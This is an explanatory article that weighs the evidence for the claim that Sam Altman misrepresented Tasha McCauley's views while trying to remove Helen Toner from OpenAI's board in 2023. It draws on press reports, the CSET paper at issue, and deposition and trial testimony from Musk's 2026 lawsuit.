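# The claim that Sam Altman misrepresented directors' views to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board

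## Who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, and why did Toner's paper cause a dispute?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2023 he tried to have Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, removed from the nonprofit board that controlled the company. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival, Anthropic. People familiar with the board's thinking told Bloomberg that, in trying to remove her, Altman had misrepresented directors' views to one another, particularly those of the director Tasha McCauley (*OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, Bloomberg report in The Star, 2023). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back in the job within a week. In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against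 OpenAI heard Toner and McCauley testify about the firing (Fortune, 2026).

### How a nonprofit came to control the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In March 2019, it announced that pursuing this mission would require investing billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it was setting up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019).

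Investors and employees could earn a capped return from the new company. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.

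OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as how much to pay out.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. In an ordinary company, the directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Fortune (2023), defines it much more broadly: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought that such statements may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided Altman's future, since OpenAI also accepted that each director had to perform the usual duties of a nonprofit's board. Under this structure, Microsoft had no board seat and no say in the decision, although it had invested $13 billion. Its chief executive, Satya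 Nadella, reportedly learned of the firing one minute before the public did.

So OpenAI's small board could replace the company's CEO without asking investors. Its membership mattered a great deal, and the board shrank in 2023.

### Six directors and three empty seats

By autumn the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. All three had been on the board since at least 2019.

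The other three directors were independent and had jobs elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and was already a director in March 2019. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She joined the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2024).

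When it announced Altman's firing, OpenAI (2023) stated that a majority of its board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity in the company. The first claim was true of the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, but in October 2023 half of the directors drew a salary from OpenAI.

The board had been larger at the start of the year, but three directors left before July, according to an article excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. One venture capitalist complained there that the board lacked much traditional governance after Hoffman left.

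The three seats stayed empty because the remaining directors could not agree on whom to appoint. The journalist Keach Hagey, author of the Altman book *The Optimist*, described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. By her account, Altman often rejected other people's candidates and proposed his own friends. According to a summary of the book by TBPN Digest (2025), the board was deadlocked over whether to add an expert in AI safety. The New York Times had reported something similar days after the firing. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the software developer Simon Willison took from its story that the directors had been fighting for over a year, and that the board had shrunk to six because of the quarrel over replacements.

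The board was so small that one departure could change who controlled appointments. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on the day Altman returned, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority. He could then have appointed friendly directors until he had a permanent majority on the only body that oversaw him. Gwern believed this was Altman's purpose and that the paper was a pretext.

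Without Toner, the board would have had three employees and two independent directors. But Altman would have had a majority only if both Brockman and Sutskever voted with him, and Sutskever was by then losing confidence in Altman. In November, Sutskever voted with the independent directors. Had Toner already gone, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have outnumbered Altman and Brockman by three to two, though Altman may not have known that in October. The vote count shows that Altman had something to gain from Toner's removal, but not that he sought it for that reason.

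### What Toner and her co-authors wrote

The paper at issue is *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in October 2023. It was written for policymakers and addresses a problem from the study of international relations, which is how a government or company can show that it means what it says about AI and how others can tell.

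Promises alone are weak evidence, since a company that plans to cut corners can promise caution as easily as one that does not. Toner and her two co-authors therefore looked at costly signals, which they define as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if they back down or fail to keep their promise. That risk makes the signal believable, because someone who was bluffing would have a reason not to send it.

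They distinguish four ways of incurring such a cost:

- *Tying hands* means making a commitment in public, for example to test and evaluate AI models, so that breaking it does visible damage.
- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as the expense of building facilities for testing.
- *Installment costs* fall in the future, as with a promise to keep submitting AI systems to verification.
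- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one of their examples.

The first of the paper's three case studies is about military AI, and the second is about how democratic governments signal their commitment to human rights and privacy in AI. Only the third is about companies. It covers how they develop and release large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and compares an example from OpenAI with one from Anthropic.

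The paper's example from OpenAI was the "system card", a document about GPT-4's risks that the company published alongside the model in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received the card well. But they thought it had been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions had overshadowed it, chiefly the release of ChatGPT four months earlier.

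"Decoding Intentions" says that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". OpenAI's customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which was presumably why the company saw no need for safety testing as detailed as GPT-4's. When ChatGPT became a sensation, competitors hurried to catch up, and some sped up or went around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a fast-track "green lane" for approving products. The paper described the result as very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also listed others' complaints about the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which concerned copyright, the working conditions of people who label training data, and how easily users could get around the safety controls.

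*Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. In a sentence quoted by The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper said this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. It classed the delay as an installment cost, arguing that giving up potential revenue made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

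The paper's passage on ChatGPT describes a release that OpenAI expected to attract little notice, and criticises it because its unplanned success drowned out a deliberate signal. Some retellings make this criticism harsher than it was. The Decoder, for example, reported that the paper accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling the hype around AI. The criticism is one comparison in the last of three case studies, and the paper's executive summary does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI company. Gwern called it "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read."

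That is fair about the length, but it may dismiss the offence too quickly. Toner, an OpenAI director, had put her name to the judgment that Anthropic, a direct competitor, had signalled its commitment to safety more credibly than OpenAI had. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Willison quoted a New York Times report, citing three people, that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out.

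### Altman's complaint and Toner's reply

Altman reprimanded Toner directly and told her that the paper put OpenAI at risk, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. In an email seen by the Times, he described their conversation and wrote that he did not feel they were "on the same page" about the damage the paper had done. He added, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." *Who is Helen Toner?* (The Week, 2023) reports that he sent the email to colleagues, so the "same page" remark is best read as his account to them of the conversation.

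The damage Altman had in mind was partly legal. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information through its chatbot. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Altman thought it would look bad for a director to criticize the company during the investigation, because regulators might conclude that OpenAI had deeper problems.

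This objection depends on who wrote the passage, regardless of its length or how many people had read it. An investigator could reasonably suppose that a director knows things about a company that an outside academic does not, and might give her words more weight than she intended.

Toner defended the paper as purely academic policy work. The text supports that description. She wrote it as part of her job at CSET, with two co-authors who were not on OpenAI's board, and it analyses signals without recommending what OpenAI should do. Her position also fits the directors' unusual duty, described above, to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits. That duty gave them more room to compare the company's safety record with a rival's than directors of an ordinary company would have. Even if she was right about her duty, the problem with the regulator would have remained.

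Toner seems to have been late in telling her colleagues about the paper. Bloomberg reported that she emailed the rest of the board about it, offering to answer questions, after Altman had voiced his concerns. Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker that she later apologised to the board for not having anticipated how the paper might come across. That apology did not withdraw anything she and her co-authors had written about OpenAI.

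The dispute was at first a fairly ordinary one between a chief executive worried about a regulator and a director who also published research. It escalated when Altman began talking to the other directors, one at a time, about replacing Toner. In those conversations, he allegedly misreported what McCauley and others thought.

### From the paper to the new board

The main events took less than two months.

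- October 2023: CSET publishes *Decoding Intentions*. Altman objects to it and, in the same month, tries to have Toner removed from the board.
- 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley vote on a video call to fire Altman and to take Brockman off the board. The date comes from Hagey's book, as reported by Futurism.
- 17 November: Sutskever tells Altman of the decision in a video meeting at noon. OpenAI announces that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and names Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigns from the company the same day.
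- 22 November: Altman is back as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever are off the board, as Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, reported that morning. Bloomberg wrote that the two women resigned, while Fortune's trial report has them "ousted"; either way, they left as Altman returned.
- 29 November: OpenAI confirms Altman's reinstatement and a new initial board of three, according to Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. D'Angelo is the only one of the six directors from October who still has a seat.

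## What is Altman said to have told other directors, and who says so?

The accusation that Altman lied about McCauley in order to remove Toner contains four separate claims:

1. Altman tried to get Toner off the board.
2. He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted her gone (the McCauley statement).
3. McCauley had said no such thing.
4. Altman knew that she had not.

Hardly anyone disputes that Altman tried to remove Toner. A person familiar with his perspective conceded this to Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker in December 2023, but denied that Altman had tried to manipulate the board. The other three claims emerged gradually between December 2023 and March 2025, mostly from anonymous sources.

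### What each account alleges

The earliest reports were about the attempt to remove Toner. In November 2023, Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote in The New York Times that Altman had "made a move to push out" a director over a paper she had co-written. They did not accuse him of misstating what another director thought. A person involved in the conversations told the reporters that senior OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether to remove Toner. According to The Week, the technology news site The Information also reported that Altman had sought other directors' help in pushing her out.

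At the start of December, Duhigg reported that when the directors Altman had approached compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal. A person familiar with the board's discussions told him that Altman would play directors off against each other "by lying about what other people thought," and that this had gone on for years. Duhigg did not name the directors who felt misrepresented.

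On 7 December The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Toner. She attributed Altman's firing to a lack of trust but, as Fortune (2023) noted, declined to discuss the incident that led to it. *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama* (2024) reports that, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, some directors decided Altman had tried to mislead one of them into thinking that another supported Toner's removal. This is close to the final version of the story, except that neither director is named.

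Bloomberg named McCauley the next day, in the report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2023) and The Star. One of its sources said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." Bloomberg called this "a characterisation McCauley resisted." Its sources also said Altman had suggested to directors that the others agreed with him that Toner should resign.

The New York Times published a second story on 9 December, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. In it, people with knowledge of the conversations said Altman had called other board members and told them McCauley wanted Toner removed. When directors later asked McCauley whether that was true, she said it was "absolutely false."

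Bloomberg and the Times agree that McCauley was the director Altman misquoted, but they describe her answer differently. She could have objected to the words "Helen's obviously got to go" and still have said something milder, such as that Toner should have warned the board about the paper. "Absolutely false" is much harder to reconcile with a milder remark. But she was answering whether she wanted Toner off the board, and she could truthfully deny that even if she had made some critical remark that Altman took, or chose to take, as support.

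Toner was the first to make the accusation under her own name. In May 2024, in The TED AI Show episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, she said the substance of the paper had nothing to do with the firing. She said the problem was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to try to push her off the board. According to Toner, this happened in late October 2023, when the board was "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire him. Hetzner (2024) also quotes that last remark in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

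She did not mention Sutskever or McCauley when she told the story, and she said she could share it because the press had already reported it so widely. Her account therefore adds a named source to the earlier reports but little new detail.

In a book excerpt published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, Keach Hagey wrote that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, according to *OpenAI #12* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). McCauley had said no such thing, and Hagey called the statement a lie. The excerpt draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

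All the accounts in the table below include the attempt to remove Toner. A dash marks a point missing from the account.

| Account | Whose view Altman misstated, and to whom | McCauley's position | Did he mean to deceive? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues, November 2023 | – | – | – | Unnamed people; an email by Altman |
| Duhigg, December 2023 | Some directors' views, to other directors | – | "Lying" | An unnamed person |
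| The Wall Street Journal, December 2023 | One director's view, to another | – | He tried to mislead | Unnamed people |
| Bloomberg, in The Star, December 2023 | McCauley's, to "some directors" | "Resisted" the quotation | "Manipulative behavior" | Unnamed people |
| The New York Times, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, December 2023 | McCauley's, to other directors | "Absolutely false" | Some directors thought he was pitting them against each other | Unnamed people |
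| Toner, May 2024 | Not specified | – | "Lying" | Toner |
| Hagey, March 2025 | McCauley's, to Sutskever | Had said no such thing | A lie | Unnamed insiders |

Bloomberg and the Times reported that Altman said this to several directors, while Hagey reports that he said it to Sutskever. All three accounts can be right if he said it more than once, but none names anyone besides Sutskever who heard it.

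### How the directors found the discrepancy

Altman allegedly spoke to the directors separately, so each knew only what he had told them. But that autumn, Sutskever and the independent directors had begun talking to each other without him. As Al-Sibai retells Hagey's excerpt, Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she speak to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati described what she saw as Altman's toxic management. Sutskever then told Toner that he had similar concerns, and secret conversations followed with the rest of the board except Altman and Brockman.

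Once the directors were comparing notes, they could easily check Altman's account of McCauley's opinion by asking her, since she was part of the conversation. The Times does not identify who asked or when.

The comparison could show that Altman's version of McCauley's view differed from her own, but not why. McCauley's opinion had passed from her to Altman, then to Sutskever, then to the others, and someone could have misheard or overstated it at any step. The obvious next step was to ask Altman about the discrepancy, but neither Bloomberg nor the Times describes anyone doing so before the firing. The directors had a reason not to ask, since they feared that he would fight back if he learned of their plans.

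They were also not neutral. The Star reports that they had been discussing Altman's possible removal since earlier in the fall, and Toner's dating puts his lobbying in the middle of those discussions. People who already distrust a colleague are quicker to see a mismatch as a lie. But they had reasons for their distrust, most importantly that Altman had allegedly done the same kind of thing before.

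Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described two such cases in The New Yorker in April 2026, after interviewing more than a hundred people about how Altman does business. Their article does not retell the attempt to remove Toner, but one of its stories closely resembles it. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his notes that Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela and accused them of plotting a coup, saying a senior executive had told him so. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said so. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told the magazine that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior." The Amodeis went on to found Anthropic, so the story comes from a competitor of OpenAI.

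The other case came from documents that Sutskever compiled before the firing. Altman apparently told Murati that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety approval, and cited OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon, he wrote back that he was "confused where sam got that impression."

In all three stories, Altman reports the view of someone who is absent, and that person later disowns it. Three such incidents are harder to put down to misunderstanding than one would be, though the pattern would look much the same if Altman tended to hear agreement where there was none. Sue Yoon, a former director, gave Farrow and Marantz roughly that explanation, saying Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but someone able to convince himself of the shifting realities of his own sales pitches. If Yoon is right, Altman may have believed what he told Sutskever.

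### How independent the accounts are

All seven accounts come from Altman, Sutskever or McCauley, directly or through others. Only Altman and Sutskever took part in the conversation that Hagey describes, and only McCauley can say with authority what she had told Altman.

Toner knew first-hand that Altman had reprimanded her, and she could describe what her colleagues told her. She was not on the calls in which he lobbied for her removal, so her statement that he lied is an inference from their accounts. She also had an obvious stake, as the target of the attempt and one of the four directors who fired him.

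The press identified its sources only loosely. Bloomberg cited people "familiar with the board's thinking," the Times cited people "with knowledge of the conversations," and Duhigg's article cited "a person familiar with the board's discussions." Three or four people could fit all of these descriptions. The most likely sources are the directors and friends or advisers they had confided in. The Times interviewed more than 25 people for its December story and Hagey interviewed dozens, but most of them could not have known what Altman said to Sutskever in private.

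Bloomberg credited The New Yorker and The New York Times with reporting some of the details earlier. OpenAI gave Bloomberg and the Times the same one-line reply, that the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. thezvi wrote that anonymous sources had confirmed that his version of events was "centrally true," but it is unclear whether they were the same sources the journalists used. He also guessed that Murati was a source for Hagey's excerpt. She was not on the board, so even if he is right, she would have been repeating what someone had told her about the McCauley statement.

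The accounts do differ in some details, however. Bloomberg published the quotation attributed to McCauley, and the Times published her flat denial. This suggests that the two newsrooms did some separate reporting, although one source could have given each a different detail. The story also stayed fairly stable as it became more specific, which lends it some support. The Journal's version of 7 December, in which one director was misled about another, fits the names that Hagey supplied 15 months later.

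The evidence that Altman tried to remove Toner is much stronger than the evidence for the rest of the claim. Altman's side admits the attempt, and the Times saw his email complaining about the paper. Someone involved in the discussions about Toner's future also described them to Metz and colleagues before the dispute over McCauley reached the press.

People familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that during the talks over his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some board members' views while lobbying for a director's removal. The board was wary, partly because an apology for one incident might make it look like the only reason for the firing. If the report is accurate, the offer would be strong evidence that Altman misstated his colleagues' views. It would be weaker evidence that he did so on purpose, since people also apologise for mistakes, and he was trying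 to get his job back. Bloomberg's sources may well have been the same directors who accused him.

So the seven accounts are better read as one account from inside the board, which several journalists heard and partly filled in, than as seven confirmations. It is fairly detailed, and nobody has produced a rival version of what McCauley said. But until someone who took part in the conversations speaks on the record, the number of articles does little to make it more credible.

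### Why McCauley's view could have mattered

None of these accounts describes a formal vote on Toner's seat. The number of votes Altman would have needed helps show what he could have gained from the McCauley statement.

On a six-member board, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority are both four votes. Four votes were also enough to remove Altman and Brockman from the board that November. The count below therefore assumes that removing Toner would have taken four votes.

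Altman could presumably have counted on Brockman's vote, and Toner would presumably have voted to stay. Altman would then have needed the votes of two of the other three directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley.

Sutskever's belief about McCauley determined whether he could expect his own vote to settle the matter. If he believed that McCauley wanted Toner out, he would count three votes for removal besides his own, and his would be the fourth, enough to remove Toner whatever D'Angelo thought. If he believed that McCauley wanted Toner to stay, he would count only two besides his own. Unless D'Angelo joined them, the board would split three to three, Toner would keep her seat, and Sutskever would have angered a colleague.

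But if Toner could not vote on her own removal and a majority of the other five directors was enough, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have removed her by three votes to two, without McCauley. McCauley's support would still have been useful because she was an independent director, and her backing would have made the move look less like OpenAI's management getting rid of a critic.

Altman would not have had this difficulty at the start of the year. By thezvi's count, five of the nine directors were then loyal to him, not including Sutskever. After three of those five left, Altman needed Sutskever's help. Yet in October, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight.

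The vote count is also a reason to doubt that the McCauley statement was a calculated lie. It could not have changed McCauley's own vote, and at any formal meeting she would have spoken for herself, exposing the falsehood to everyone Altman had told. It could only have worked before such a meeting, in one of two ways. Sutskever and D'Angelo might each have agreed to remove Toner because they thought the others already had, which would have given Altman four votes without McCauley's. Or Toner might have resigned before any vote, on hearing that her colleagues wanted her gone. Bloomberg's report fits the second possibility, since its sources said Altman had told directors that the others thought Toner should resign.

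Either plan would have depended on the directors not talking to each other for a week or two. That was unlikely on a board of six, which supports those who think Altman was careless. But he did not know that Sutskever and the independent directors were already meeting without him, and because he had always been the main channel between them, he might have thought the risk was small.

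## How has Altman answered, and what has sworn testimony added?

Altman has answered the accusation mostly in general terms. Since October 2025, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Altman have also testified under oath, and some of their testimony directly concerns the McCauley statement.

### Altman's replies since 2023

The most specific reply from Altman's side was also one of the earliest. The person who denied to Duhigg in December 2023 that Altman had manipulated the board also said that Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted", but did not say what Altman had told anyone. That reply would be true whether Altman had misquoted McCauley by mistake or had never mentioned her. OpenAI told Bloomberg and the Times that Altman remembered the conversations differently, but nobody explained how he remembered them.

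On 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced that the WilmerHale review was over, Altman apologised in his own name. He wrote on X that he had believed a former board member, plainly Toner, was harming the company, and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care. Unlike the apology that Bloomberg's sources said he had offered in November 2023, this one was for how he had treated a colleague and did not mention misrepresenting anyone's views.

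Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked Altman about the wider charge of dishonesty for their April 2026 New Yorker profile. People on a call soon after the firing told them that the board had pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and that he had replied, "I can't change my personality." One board member took this to mean that he lied and was not going to stop. Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the exchange and might have meant that he tried to be "a unifying force." Zvi remarked in *OpenAI #16* that Altman did not deny the quotation.

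Altman also told Farrow and Marantz that he had avoided conflict too much, especially early in his career. That could explain some of what happened in October 2023, since someone who dislikes confrontation may find it easier to say that a colleague wants a person gone than to say he wants it himself. But Altman had already reprimanded Toner directly over the paper, so he was not avoiding that conflict.

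### Sutskever's support for removing Toner

In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about the CSET paper (transcript, pp. 303–304). He no longer remembered what it criticised, but he remembered that it praised Anthropic, and he said he had found it a strange thing for Toner to write. Asked whether it was appropriate for a director, he said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate."

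Eddy then asked whether he had talked with anyone about Toner being asked to leave. He said he had, "at least, with Sam," but could not remember the specifics. When Eddy asked whether he had supported removing her or asking her to leave, he said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

Eddy was working for the defence, and her questions suggest that OpenAI wanted to show Altman had good reason to want Toner gone. Just before this, she had asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of the connection. Eddy seems to have been implying that Toner was not a disinterested judge of Anthropic. That might be a reason to replace a director, but it has no bearing on whether Altman quoted McCauley accurately.

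Sutskever's admission is credible partly because it does not help the side he took in November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman. He confirmed the report by Metz and colleagues that he had taken part in discussions about removing Toner, and added that he, like Altman, had been in favour. If Altman told other directors that Sutskever shared his view, that may have been true.

It also means that with Sutskever's and Brockman's support, Altman would have had three of the four votes he probably needed, and McCauley's would have been the fourth.

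Sutskever did not say when he expressed his support, and much depends on the timing. If the paper had already convinced him, Altman had little need to invent an ally to persuade him. If he decided only after hearing that McCauley wanted Toner out, the statement about McCauley may have persuaded him, as Altman's accusers think Altman intended. Sutskever's low opinion of the paper makes it plausible that he reached his decision on his own, but he could have thought the paper inappropriate and still hesitated to remove a colleague until he heard that an independent director agreed.

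He was also poorly placed to judge McCauley's views for himself. He told Eddy that he had not interacted with Toner very often in 2023 before their conversation about Altman's management, and that he did not see much of McCauley either. So he would have had little basis for questioning what Altman told him, and Altman had little reason to expect him to check.

In this exchange, Eddy did not ask whether Altman had said anything about McCauley, and Sutskever did not mention her. Two years later, Sutskever could not recall the details of the conversation in which he most likely heard the McCauley statement.

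### McCauley's one-word answer

McCauley has confirmed under oath, in a one-word answer, that Altman misrepresented her. In January 2026 the court unsealed parts of depositions given in 2025, and the journalist Alex Heath published excerpts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). In the excerpt from McCauley's deposition, a lawyer went through a list of incidents and asked whether each was among those that led the board to fire Altman. One was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board." McCauley answered, "Yes."

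This is the best evidence so far that the statement was false. Her earlier denials had reached the public only through unnamed sources.

Still, it was a leading question. The word "misrepresentation" was the lawyer's, and the question was strictly about the reasons for the firing. McCauley might have answered the same way whether Altman had invented her opinion or merely exaggerated it. In the published exchange, nobody asked her what she had told Altman about Toner or the paper.

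But she did not agree to everything automatically. When the lawyer asked about Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board, she replied more cautiously that the failure to add one had "exacerbated our concerns." On a claim about what OpenAI's legal department had said, she added that the directors had seen screenshots. She could have qualified the item about herself too, but did not.

Toner also told the story under oath, in a recorded deposition that the court played to the jury in early May 2026. In her account, as summarised in The Verge's live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Altman had told Sutskever that another board member suggested Toner should resign, but that board member said "she'd never said it." The summary doesn't name the board member, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board.

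The blog gives a reporter's paraphrase, so the exact words may not be Toner's. She was also not a first-hand witness to what Altman told Sutskever. Her testimony adds a named source, speaking under penalty of perjury, for the version that Hagey had published from unnamed insiders.

### Altman on the witness stand

Altman testified in Oakland on 12 May 2026, questioned first by his own side's lawyer, William Savitt. He said the directors who fired him would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to discuss the reasons. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz, 2026). He said of his relations with the old board, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

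That remark is sometimes the closest he comes to an answer, and it is broad enough to mean that he misread McCauley, that Sutskever misheard him, or that the directors misjudged him in general. He made it while answering friendly questions, before Musk's lawyer began questioning him.

That lawyer, Steven Molo, opened the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth and whether he had misled people he worked with, Altman avoided a direct answer and eventually said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

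Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed with their assessments. The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said, but that he did not agree. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Lopatto wrote that the judge wanted Molo to move on after more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar.

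Altman has denied under oath that he was dishonest, but only in response to a broad question from Molo that covered four people and years of complaints. The Mendocino Voice describes the cross-examination at length and mentions no question about what Altman told Sutskever about McCauley. Molo seems to have wanted the jury to distrust Altman, and a long list of accusers served that purpose better than a close examination of one conversation.

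The verdict did not settle the claim either. Musk had accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman's firing was relevant mainly as evidence about his character. While McCauley's recorded testimony played, Lopatto complained that it had little to do with Musk's donations or any promises made to him.

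On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). They concluded that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so they did not have to decide whether Altman or his former directors were telling the truth about 2023. Neither the jurors nor the judge made any findings on the substance of Musk's allegations, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. Musk said he would appeal.

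### Invention, exaggeration or mistake?

The gap between what Altman reportedly told Sutskever and what McCauley says she thought has four possible explanations. Sutskever may have misreported what Altman said, or Altman may have misread McCauley, exaggerated a milder remark of hers, or made up her view.

An error by Sutskever is the explanation that fits the record least well. It is possible, because Toner and McCauley apparently learned from him what Altman had said. He also admitted in his deposition that he had believed damaging information about Altman from Murati without checking it, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." But he heard this statement from Altman himself, and the directors compared notes within weeks, while his memory was fresh. Bloomberg and the Times both reported that Altman had said it to more than one director, and if so,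 Sutskever's retelling cannot be the whole explanation. And if Altman really offered to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, he did not think at the time that Sutskever had misquoted him.

Altman may have honestly misread other directors' views. That explanation is closer to his talk of misunderstandings, and Sutskever's testimony makes it more plausible than it looked in 2023. At least one of Altman's colleagues thought the paper was close to inappropriate and supported removing Toner. Altman might have assumed that others felt the same and taken a polite or noncommittal answer from McCauley as agreement.

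The reported wording makes a misreading less plausible. According to Bloomberg's source, Altman quoted McCauley as saying, "Helen's obviously got to go," and the lawyer used the word "obviously" again when questioning McCauley two years later. It is much easier to mistake silence for consent than for such a blunt statement. A misreading is more plausible if Altman said something vaguer, such as that McCauley was on board, and the quotation took shape as others repeated it.

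A possible explanation that needs fewer assumptions is that Altman exaggerated, turning some milder criticism of the paper into a demand that Toner go. McCauley's "Yes" is consistent with that, because an exaggeration is also a misrepresentation, and neither of her reported denials in 2023 rules it out. None of the accounts describes what she and Altman said to each other about the paper.

Altman could still have lied if he exaggerated McCauley's view rather than inventing it. If he knew that she had only complained about the paper but told Sutskever that she wanted Toner out, he deceived Sutskever.

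The case for outright invention rests on motive and on Altman's earlier conduct. For example, Toner said in her deposition that Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that this did not meet the standard the board had agreed on, which concerned companies that trained their own advanced models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Other directors had questions too.

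At Toner's urging, Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about the communication problems first. She testified that she later learned Altman had never tried to resolve them and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked the product's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove a director who was overseeing the company more actively.

If Toner's account is accurate, Altman had tried to remove a director by writing to the whole board, and had failed because the others could question his reasons together. Six months later he approached directors separately. That change would make sense if he wanted to control what each of them heard, but equally if he wanted to sound out colleagues on a delicate subject. The account also comes from a director whom Altman later tried to remove.

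Sutskever's testimony is again the best evidence against the claim that Altman invented McCauley's view. Altman had little reason to lie to Sutskever, who may already have agreed with him, and he risked a good deal if Sutskever ever spoke to McCauley.

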